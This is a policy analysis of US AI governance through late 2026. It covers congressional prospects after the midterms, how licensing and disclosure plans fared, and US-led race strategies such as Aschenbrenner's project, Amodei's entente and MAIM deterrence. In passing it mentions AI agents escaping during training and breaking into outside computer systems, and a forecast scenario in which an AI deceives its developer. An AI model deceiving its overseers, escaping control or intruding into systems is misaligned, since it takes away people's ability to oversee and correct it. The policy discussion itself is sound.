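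A later president could reinstate a revoked order, but that would not fix a plan that depended on continuous oversight. Companies can train several generations of models in four years, and officials would have missed the chance to stop or change any of them.

The calculation can also underestimate how long a policy's effects last, because it counts legal instruments and ignores habits. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with government testers after Trump revoked Order 14110, and more companies later joined them. A plan that needs only willing developers to cooperate may therefore do better than these odds suggest, though a plan that has to compel unwilling developers can't rely on habit.

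### Why a rule that is easy to change can be better

Durability is a drawback when the technology changes quickly. A compute threshold like Biden's, for example, may soon be out of date. A president can correct a threshold in an order within days, but if Congress set the number in a statute, a mistake could last for decades. Gridlock makes it hard to repeal a good statute or fix a bad one. The current Congress had passed only 121 laws by autumn 2026, the second fewest of any Congress in four decades, according to a Pew count in Sanders (2026), *Trump says he'll become 'Mr. Veto' if Democrats win midterms*.

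People who want strict oversight also have reasons to value reversibility. The next president could revoke Trump's order against state AI laws, but could not quickly end a permanent statutory ban on state safety rules.

These are good reasons to keep a policy's details flexible, but weaker reasons to let the whole policy disappear after an election. Congress could require developers to report and test their models while letting an agency raise or lower the threshold. It could also set an expiry date, so a later Congress would have to look at the evidence and vote again.

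The reason for reversing a policy also matters. The administration lifted its export directive on Anthropic's models after the company strengthened their security, which is how a temporary restriction ought to work. Trump revoked the reporting duty without evidence that it had failed or slowed anyone down.

### The November 2026 election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

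These majorities are large, but Democrats would still need Republican votes to make law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican senators. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If everyone votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

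Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, and predicted that after a month or two of vetoes they would "make a deal". El Cronista's *Veto, veto, veto* reports that he had used the veto ten times in his first term and only twice in his second, but Republicans had controlled both houses throughout the second.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a frontier AI law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, one that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it because the midterm defeat could turn him against his advisers and because AI companies are softening their opposition. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Hashim is right that four Republican senators could be won over.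 His forecast about Trump is much more speculative, since the president had promised weeks earlier not to hinder the industry.

Democrats could attach AI provisions to bills that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill or government funding bills. A defence bill can change the law permanently, as the one containing the National AI Initiative Act did, but a condition in a yearly spending bill usually expires when the funding does.

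Congressional committees can issue subpoenas and hold hearings without Trump's signature, and the Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees. Documents a committee publishes will stay public whoever wins the next election, but publishing them does not oblige developers to do anything. The power to demand more documents will pass to Republicans if they win back their majorities in 2028.

An official told Reuters, as Sanders reports, that senior White House staff were studying what Trump could legally do without the new Congress and where he could push the limits of his authority. If he makes AI policy without Congress for the next two years, his successor will be able to revoke much of it in January 2029.

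The Democrats who will lead Congress have made firmer promises to investigate than to pass any particular law. After Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, incoming speaker Hakeem Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer also promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's executives. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can refuse this request unless a committee issues subpoenas.

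Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. If private citizens could sue under it, the law would still have force under an administration that chose not to enforce it.

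Democrats have not agreed on who should lead this work. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint House-Senate committee. House members from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems fail. It has more than two dozen members.

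## Which plans relied on a US government willing to regulate?

Most of the well-known transition plans from 2023 and 2024 relied on Washington to regulate AI developers, but they needed very different amounts of regulation. A few needed only disclosure and testing, while others needed federal officials to license or forbid training runs, or to lead an international regime. Trump's policies did the least harm to the disclosure plans, because states and cooperative companies supplied part of what was missing, but they removed the first step of the plans that depended on licences. Hardly any of these plans came with a prediction that Washington would follow it, so the turn is stronger evidence about their chances of being adopted than about whether their advice was good.

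### Disclosure and testing

In July 2023, 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks made a detailed case for government oversight in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper gave three reasons why frontier models need rules of their own. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer has not noticed, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after its release, and models spread quickly. Meta, for example, shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers who applied for them, but within a week people had posted them on several public websites.

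The group thought self-regulation by companies was unlikely to provide enough protection. They wanted experts, companies and public-interest groups to develop safety standards, and regulators to get information through required reports, audits and whistleblower protections. To make companies comply, governments could start with voluntary certification and move on to fines or licences. But the group would have required licences only for the riskiest AI, and only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. In the near term, they therefore mostly needed Washington to require disclosure and testing.

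Anthropic made a similar request in *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, days before Trump won the election. The company wanted a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety policies like its own, and some way to check that developers followed them. It urged governments to act within 18 months, a period that ended in April 2026. Anthropic preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act fast enough, so it suggested state laws as a backstop.

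*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* points out that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is a disclosure law. It does not set a safety standard that a model must meet before release or let anyone block a model that looks dangerous.

### Licences and prohibitions

A licensing law could require a company to get the government's permission before training a model, releasing one, or both. Anderljung and colleagues compared this with the rules for airlines, drug makers and banks. They saw good reasons to require a licence from the training stage, since thieves can steal a model before its release and a company may use it internally without selling it. The agent incidents of 2026 support this view, because some of the agents escaped during training.

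The most detailed licensing plan came from Gladstone AI, which the State Department had hired to study the dangers of advanced AI. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed that the executive branch impose temporary safeguards on developers. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and issue licences. The State Department did not endorse the plan. By June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) was asking Congress only to "explore" licensing, liability and whistleblower protections.

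The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted a statute of this kind. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) would have required permits for advanced AI, monitored AI hardware, changed liability rules and set up a dedicated government office with emergency powers. The center's director argued, without giving a date, that Congress had to pass the bill before AI systems became too powerful to control (Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). He also defended the emergency powers by noting that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Even under the statute, then, using them for longer would have required a willing president.

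People at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposed a more drastic plan. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) called for countries to immediately pass laws that would stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would then create international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing under rivalry between states. Only then would researchers work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

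The group's brief for American officials, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, explains how this might work in the United States. Congress would turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department. It would prohibit superintelligent AI, AI systems that improve other AI systems, and AI that breaks out of its environment. A board could order companies to shut down dangerous models. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

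- a training licence for models above 10^25 operations;
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 operations per second;
- an application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model.

These thresholds are much lower than Biden's. The training threshold, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of the one he used for reporting. The data-centre threshold is a thousandth of his, or about a hundred H200 chips. A data centre of that size, running at full speed, would take more than three years to reach the training threshold. Setting the data-centre threshold this low would make it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a training run among small data centres, but it would also bring in many operators that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

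Before the election, the blogger starship006 (2024) appreciated the effort behind *A Narrow Path* but thought its safety conditions were fairly burdensome and the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wanted a limit on computing power to keep AI from becoming both general and superhuman. He first argued for this in the essay *Close the Gates* (Aguirre 2023), which he expanded into *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order. In his example of how to apply the limit, the US executive branch asks companies, on national security grounds, not to start any training run above 10^27 operations. Within about a year, it requires licences through an executive order or an existing agency. The plan can therefore start without Congress, but it depends completely on the president, and later on his successor.

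### Leading other countries

Some plans needed the United States to regulate its own companies and then persuade other countries to do the same. The clearest example is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which proposed an international agreement loosely modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Member states would hold frontier developers to shared safety standards, spread the benefits of AI to poorer members, and keep dangerous AI away from countries outside the agreement.

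The plan relies on control of advanced chips. The United States and its allies produce more than 90 per cent of the value in the supply chain for advanced semiconductors, according to O'Keefe. They could offer members access to chips and cut off any country that broke the rules. An international organisation would write the standards and send inspectors, but each country would apply them through its own laws.

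O'Keefe wrote that the plan would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments could be trusted to regulate them "rigorously and in good faith". He warned that a government might instead go easy on its leading companies for the sake of national security. This is quite close to what happened in 2025, when the administration cited competition with rivals as a reason not to regulate American developers.

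Export controls alone would not make the plan work. The United States can deny a country chips, but other governments would have little reason to accept safety limits that it did not apply to its own companies. US allies could not easily take its place, since most leading frontier developers are American.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* sets out a plan that needed less from Washington at first. Countries would restrict AI development only when it came too close to a loss of control, as judged by the public AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries. The American institute still exists under another name and has the expertise to contribute. But its advice would not be binding, so the treaty also needs a US government willing to stop its own companies on the institute's advice.

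### What each plan needed

The table begins with the plans that needed the least from Washington.

| Plan | Federal step | Instrument | Needed by | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Disclosure and safety standards, with licences if risks prove severe | Regulation, probably under a new statute | Disclosure soon, licences when evidence justifies them | Covers mainly willing developers |
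| Anthropic's targeted regulation | Published safety policies and checks on them | Federal statute, with state laws as a backstop | April 2026 | State laws do part of the job |
| Center for AI Policy | Permits and emergency powers | Statute | Before AI is too powerful to control | The main controls never start |
| Harris and colleagues | Temporary safeguards, then a licensing agency | Executive action, then statute | Safeguards by early 2027, agency from 2028 | No time gained for the later steps |
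| Keep the Future Human | A pause, then licences | Executive request, then an executive order or agency rule | Licences about a year after the pause | Companies can keep training larger models |
| *A Narrow Path* | A ban on building superintelligence | Statute, then international institutions | Immediately | American companies can keep trying to build it |
| *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* | Testing, and a promise to act on the results | Treaty | Before AI nears loss of control | A warning that nobody has to obey |
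| O'Keefe | Safety regulation at home and leadership abroad | National law, export controls and an international agreement | While the US and its allies control the chip supply | Little reason for other countries to join |

Most of these plans tie their deadlines to when AI reaches some level of ability, not to a calendar date. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen, so a government could miss a deadline without realising it.

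### Gladstone's plan breaks at the first step

Harris and colleagues thought AI was advancing so fast that new policies might be out of date by the time they took effect. So they planned for the executive branch to act first, over one to three years, while Congress prepared a permanent system for year four and beyond. Counting from the plan's date of 26 February 2024, the first period ends in February 2027 and the second begins in February 2028.

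In the first period, the executive branch would create an observatory to follow advanced AI and a task force to oversee developers. It would also impose temporary safety rules on developers and control the supply of AI chips. These measures were meant to slow AI development enough for the government to train staff, prepare for emergencies and fund safety research. Congress would then set up the licensing agency, and the United States would work to write similar safeguards into international law.

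To explain how strict the rules should be, Harris and colleagues used what they called a breakout timeline. This is the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. Their example rules aimed for 18 months to train a model as good as GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. Suppose such a model takes 2 × 10^25 operations. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so a developer could reach that total with:

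(2 × 10^25) / (4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 4.3 × 10^17 operations per second

That is about 430 H200 chips running at full speed. To keep the breakout time at 18 months, officials would have to stop anyone from using more than this without permission. If researchers found a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the limit would fall to about 215 chips. A regulator would have to keep adjusting its thresholds, and Harris and colleagues expected it to do so.

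Biden carried out little of the plan. His reporting requirement gave officials some of the information the observatory would have collected, and his diffusion rule would have controlled chip exports. He did not impose general safety rules on developers. Trump revoked the order to collect reports eleven months into Gladstone's schedule, and his officials stopped enforcing the diffusion rule four months later.

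Parts of the plan can survive without compulsory rules. Trump's officials have tested models, published advice on AI incidents and recommended research on control. But Harris and colleagues wanted this work done in the time gained by the temporary safeguards. Without those safeguards, developers keep building more capable models while the government prepares, and a licensing agency in 2028 would face much more powerful systems than planned.

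States cannot fill the gap because they don't control exports, and a company that volunteers for testing can stop. The federal government could still revive the plan. In June 2026 it used an existing law to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market. So the first step failed mainly because the administration did not want general rules, even though it had some of the powers needed to start on them.

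### *Frontier AI Regulation* degrades

Anderljung and colleagues proposed four minimum safety standards. Each would still apply, in a weaker form, to a developer that finished training a new frontier model in December 2026.

**Risk assessment** calls for the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities and for how well people can control it. Most leading developers already do some of this, and state laws require the largest to publish information about how they manage risks. But no federal official can require a developer to run a test it has decided to skip.

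The developer should let independent outside experts examine the model. CAISI can do this if the company agrees, but Meta was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May 2026.

**Release decisions.** The results should determine whether the company releases the model and with what safeguards. The loss is greatest here because the company makes this decision itself. Officials might still impose an export control, as they did with Anthropic.

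**Monitoring after release.** If someone discovers a new danger, the developer should reassess the model and improve its safeguards. State incident-reporting laws help with this, and companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice.

The plan therefore still works for a careful developer that wants outside help, but it works badly for a careless one. This weakness matters more here than in most industries because of the three problems that Anderljung and colleagues started from. If one company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, its competitors' good behaviour cannot undo the release. The group had already written in 2023 that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient.

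But they had also warned against regulating too early. A government that acts before it has good tests and expert staff may write rules that soon go out of date, burden small companies or favor the largest ones. Federal testers have kept working since 2025 and improved their methods, so Congress could use their work if it passes a law. The FRONTIER Act would provide much of what the group wanted. A two- or three-year delay in federal rules hurts this plan, but it does not undo the work that precedes them.

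### Plans that needed little from Washington

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who works on AI risk, proposed that developers promise to take specific precautions if their models reach specific levels of ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to keep it from helping such users and protect its weights from theft. A developer that could not yet do both would delay the model. Karnofsky hoped that regulators might enforce such promises later, but companies could adopt them at once, without a new law, as Anthropic had already done in its first scaling policy in September 2023. These commitments do not rely on a US government willing to regulate, so they are not in the table.

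*The Checklist* (2024) is a personal account by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, of what a company like his would have to get right. The company would stay close enough to the frontier to study the newest models, protect their weights and decide in advance when to strengthen its safeguards. Later it would use AI systems to do much of the safety research needed for their successors. Bowman expected governments to be heavily involved by the time AI was broadly superhuman, but he left most of the earlier work to the company.

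The 2025 orders removed almost nothing that a plan like this needs. It depends on a careful company staying near the front with enough time to do the safety work, even though competitors may skip it. A law could give the company more time by holding its competitors to the same standard.

Bowman's plan also depends on the government not obstructing it, which seemed a safe assumption in 2024, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A company-led plan can work without federal regulation, but it is at risk if the government punishes the company for being careful.

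### Prediction and recommendation

The federal turn counts against plans that predicted the US government would regulate AI, and any measures that depended on that prediction might fail. A plan that only recommended regulation was not wrong just because the government didn't follow the recommendation.

By this test, most of the plans still hold up as advice. Anderljung and colleagues expected that government involvement "will be required", meaning that it was necessary, not that Congress would provide it. Harris and colleagues called for urgent intervention, and *A Narrow Path* says what countries should do. O'Keefe came closest to relying on a prediction about how governments would behave, and he said it might be wrong.

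In July 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) acknowledged that the election and a short congressional calendar made major legislation harder to pass. The group turned to cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. That same month, the podcast episode *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024) discussed whether such proposals were feasible amid "congressional stagnation". Congress had not passed a licensing law under Biden either, so the turn was not the only reason these plans failed. Trump replaced a president who might have signed such a law, and he ended the modest executive measures that might have led to one.

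*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is the main example of an actual forecast. In one of its two endings, the leading American developer slows down after finding evidence that its AI is deceiving it. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give the company computing power from its competitors. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not recommend this ending.

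The turn has not refuted *AI 2027*, which was written after Trump's January orders and sets most of its important events in 2027 or later. The scenario also requires a government that would seize control in an emergency using the Defense Production Act, not one that would regulate in advance. Hegseth's threat to use the same act against Anthropic suggests that officials might take such a step, though he wanted to remove safety limits. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five others went beyond forecasting and recommended spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

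Even sound advice loses practical value when nobody is likely to follow it. Suppose that in 2024 a licensing law had a 10 per cent chance of passing and would have halved the risk of an AI catastrophe, while a disclosure law had a 50 per cent chance and would have cut the risk by a tenth. On average, each would have reduced the risk by 5 per cent:

0.10 × 50% = 5%

0.50 × 10% = 5%

If the turn lowered those chances to 2 per cent for licences and 30 per cent for disclosure, the expected reductions would be 1 per cent and 3 per cent. Someone with limited time and money might then reasonably campaign for disclosure, even if their opinion of licences hadn't changed. These numbers are invented, and a campaign for a strong law can sometimes help a weaker one pass. But people might change their plans for this kind of reason without having been wrong before the turn.

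The turn gives one reason to doubt the recommendations themselves. A licensing agency needs the power to stop a company from training or selling a model, and an administration could use that power against companies it dislikes. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this danger hard to dismiss. ControlAI had planned for part of it by giving its regulator commissioners from both parties with staggered terms. The president would still nominate them and choose the chair, so the design would limit political abuse without ruling it out.

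## Did the dominance agenda follow the strategies for a US-led race?

The dominance agenda followed these strategies only in part. Their proponents wanted speed, but they also wanted the government to keep model weights from foreign spies, keep chips from China, agree terms with allies, and build enough of a lead to be able to slow down. Trump's officials adopted the goal of winning and made it easier to build data centres, but they did much less about the rest. By early December 2026 the federal government had no project to build superintelligence.

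### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the best-known national-project strategy in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might contract with developers, as it does with Boeing, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud providers, but he did not expect the army to take over the companies. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

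Aschenbrenner called this mainly a prediction, but he also argued that it was the only sane option. He thought no company could keep its secrets from a determined foreign state, and no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon ever built. He called licences and safety standards a "category error" because he thought regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed it up. Someone might then have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run by three months, while hearing that China had stolen the model.

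The lead over China matters in Aschenbrenner's plan because it would give the project time to pause and make sure that the AI was safe. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagined a six-month delay for this in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead afterwards, but a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop.

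Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once the United States was clearly going to win the race, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thought an earlier treaty would be unstable because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a simpler proposal that set no safety conditions. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with help from the Pentagon. The commission defined AGI as AI that at least matches people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. It also wanted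 the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, according to a comment on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024).

### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a strategy for democracies to lead in AI, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

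This plan needs the democracies to act together and to have something valuable that other countries can get only by joining, but it does not need the government to run the developers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The fourth strategy is partly an argument against the others. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rejected an American Manhattan Project for AI because they thought China would attack it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI.

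*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which it said already existed in outline. If one country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, it may lose control of the AI and endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way. They might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expects such sabotage has much less reason to try to build superintelligence first.

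A simple calculation shows what deterrence depends on. Let V be what a country gains if its project succeeds, C what it loses if rivals wreck the project, and s the chance that they manage to. Trying is worthwhile if:

(1 − s) × V > s × C

As an invented example, suppose a country gains 100 if its attempt succeeds (V) and loses 50 if it is sabotaged (C). The attempt is worthwhile as long as the chance of sabotage (s) is below two-thirds. At 80 per cent, the country expects to lose 20. If it hardens its data centres and cuts the chance to 40 per cent, it expects to gain 40, so better defences can make deterrence fail.

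*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to keep deterrence stable by agreeing on how each side would escalate, making data centres more transparent, and placing them far from cities.

Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to keep AI chips and weaponizable models away from terrorists and small pariah states, and to make more chips in the United States. *Against racing to AGI* does not count MAIM as racing, since both sides slow down. To follow Hendrycks and colleagues, the federal government would therefore have to give up trying to get far ahead in superintelligence.

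### The strategies and the federal record

The table compares what the strategies needed with what the federal government had done by early December 2026.

| Feature | Who wanted it | Federal record | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government control of the project | Aschenbrenner, the commission | No such project; occasional pressure on individual developers | Weak |
| Rapid building at home | Aschenbrenner, Amodei | Faster permits and federal land since July 2025 | Strong |
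| Laboratory security against foreign states | Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues | Draft guidance and planned partnerships, no required standard for companies | Weak |
| Denial of chips to China | Aschenbrenner, Amodei | Licensing kept, but nearly 880,000 chips approved for sale by May 2026 | Mixed |
| Shared terms with allies | Aschenbrenner, Amodei | Allied group in the diffusion rule dropped in 2025, export packages offered instead | Weak |
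| A lead spent on safety | Aschenbrenner | Voluntary tests and some research, no plan to slow down | Very weak |

**Government control.** The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. In the order, he compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform and use it to train scientific models and AI agents. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them.

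This is a large government programme that uses AI for science. It didn't merge the frontier developers, put their best models under federal command or make superintelligence its goal, and its funding depended on Congress. But its platform does have federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and the vetting of users. In these areas, the government required more of scientists using its own computers than of the companies building frontier models.

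Stargate, which Trump announced in January 2025, is comparable in cost to the Manhattan Project as a share of national income. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4 per cent of American national income at their peaks. That would now be about $100 billion a year, roughly what the companies behind Stargate had committed. The article describes Stargate as an apparent step towards Aschenbrenner's project. Stargate moves towards the buildings and power supply he wanted, but private companies own it and decide what to train there.

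The government pressured developers in 2026 but did not take them over. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and the June export directive support Aschenbrenner's prediction that Washington would not leave such powerful technology entirely to private companies. But he wanted a lasting chain of command responsible for safety, which short disputes with one company do not provide.

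His forecast could still come true, since he gave the government until 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to change opinion in Washington. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The White House responded with a one-page voluntary accord and a task force to coordinate policy, much less than he predicted.

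Federal policy comes closest to the race strategies on data centres and power. Aschenbrenner thought electricity would limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would. He noted that in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. Trump's July 2025 order on permits addressed this problem directly, but none of the four federal sites chosen for data centres was finished by late August 2026.

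Aschenbrenner also insisted that American companies should build their clusters in the United States, not in "dictatorships that offer easy money". The administration has been less strict about this. MGX, one of Stargate's founding investors, is based in Abu Dhabi, and The New Atlantis notes that technology companies are planning data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

**Security against theft.** This is probably the most serious gap for anyone who wants a US lead. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguished between stealing a finished model's weights and stealing algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer train a better model with the same chips. He guessed that such secrets could soon be worth a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, whereas export controls raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. Suppose a Chinese company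 pays three times as much for computing but steals methods that make each chip ten times as useful:

10 / 3 ≈ 3.3

It then gets more than three times as much from its budget as it would have from cheap chips and its own methods. The figures are rough guesses from 2024, and Chinese researchers may discover some of the same methods themselves. But they show why strict chip controls can be a poor choice for a country with weak laboratory security.

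Aschenbrenner wanted data centres with no outside network connections and defences like those of a secure military base. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He accepted that this would slow developers. A company that loses 10 per cent of its speed may fall behind a careless competitor, but the country is better off if every company accepts the loss than if China steals everything. That is a good argument for a rule that binds every company, yet federal officials have offered only guidance and partnerships. Trump had also revoked the companies' duty to tell the government how they protected their model weights.

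*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the founders of Gladstone AI, claimed that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders cannot check this claim. The report also warned that a national project would be hard to set up and secure, so moving the researchers to a government site would not be enough.

**Chips and allies.** The H200 approvals went against the views of both Aschenbrenner and Amodei, but the November 2026 rule on rented chips moved policy back towards those views. Hendrycks and colleagues worried more about chips reaching terrorists and rogue states, and wanted governments to know where every advanced chip was. The diffusion rule would have supplied some of that information.

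Aschenbrenner modelled his proposed alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. He wanted the alliance to include Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies. He also proposed sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with a wider group of countries if they gave up building their own. Trump's export programme sells American AI to other countries, but buyers do not have to accept shared limits on superintelligence, and allies get no say in how American companies build it.

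If the best Chinese developers are about eight months behind, as CAISI's May 2026 estimate suggests, the six-month delay Aschenbrenner described would leave the United States two months ahead. This is only an illustration, because the estimate is rough and theft could erase the lead. Still, it suggests that the United States could delay somewhat for safety and stay ahead, but only if someone could get several competing companies to slow down together. The administration has not arranged this, and companies that coordinate a slowdown without a law allowing it may face antitrust suits.

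### Shared words and different aims

The federal documents often resemble the race strategies more in wording than in policy. The clearest example is "dominance", which Trump made the purpose of American AI policy in January 2025. In March, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that rivals would sabotage an attempt at "unilateral AI dominance". Aschenbrenner and Amodei value a lead for what the leader can do with it, such as slowing down or offering its rivals a settlement. The July 2025 Action Plan also calls for winning the race, but it doesn't describe a later stage in which the winner does either.

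References to the Manhattan Project can also be misleading, because the commission used the comparison for a race to AGI, while Trump's Genesis order used it for a scientific platform. The official label "Super Intelligence" covers all AI, so it isn't evidence of a race to AGI either.

In some ways, the 2025 policy was closer to the "hands-off" strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues rejected, which has no required safety tests, chip controls or limits on releasing model weights. Less than two months after Trump's January orders, they called this approach "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" for national security. Trump did not require safety tests, and his Action Plan encouraged the open release of weights, but he kept export licensing for chips.

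### What the strategists said about the policy

In February 2025, after Trump took office, commission members Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken continued to make the case for its proposal in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). According to the article, politicians of both parties wanted to outcompete China, while the administration and Congress planned little regulation of AI. Light regulation alone did not carry out the commission's project, which would have needed a lot of public money and government direction.

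Aschenbrenner published his essays before Trump's return and wrote that a government project would be necessary "regardless of the Administration". This addresses objections to a particular president, but not the concern that this president might do the job badly. Aschenbrenner admitted that he wasn't confident a government project would be competent, and called this perhaps the most important open question.

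Amodei has criticized the policy most openly. In another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he opposed selling chips to China. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The same concern was behind one of the two limits in his dispute with the Pentagon a month later. In June, he wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025, but that the risks were now clear enough to justify binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down.

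His experience poses a problem for the entente strategy, which assumes that the leading democracy will use its advantage with restraint. The American government tried to drive out a company that insisted on two limits.

### Would a US project make China race harder?

Critics argue that a US race would create the competition its supporters fear. When the commission published its recommendation, The Obsolete Newsletter complained that it called for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* similarly argues that Amodei's hostility to China makes a dangerous race more likely.

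Aschenbrenner replies that China will join the race anyway once AI is obviously powerful and profitable, so the United States should prepare early. He conceded in 2024 that the Chinese government had not yet recognized the importance of AGI. This weakens his case for an open national project, since announcing one would probably alert that government, but not his case for security, which would slow Chinese developers whatever their government intends. By 2026 Chinese companies were competing with American ones, but strong commercial models are not proof of a state project to build superintelligence.

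A US project could also provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that satellites could see a large compound in the desert and missiles could hit it. Aschenbrenner shares some of this fear. He expects strong temptations to strike first and hopes his offer to China would prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make that offer only when an American victory was certain, and China might attack before then to avoid negotiating from defeat. An earlier offer would reduce this risk, but it would face his objection that a country could secretly break the agreement.

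### Who would control the winner?

The head of a successful project might gain more power than any previous ruler. Aschenbrenner answers that someone will have this power in any case, and that it is safer with an elected government than with a private chief executive who might use superintelligence to overthrow that government. He relies on courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders as checks on this power, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

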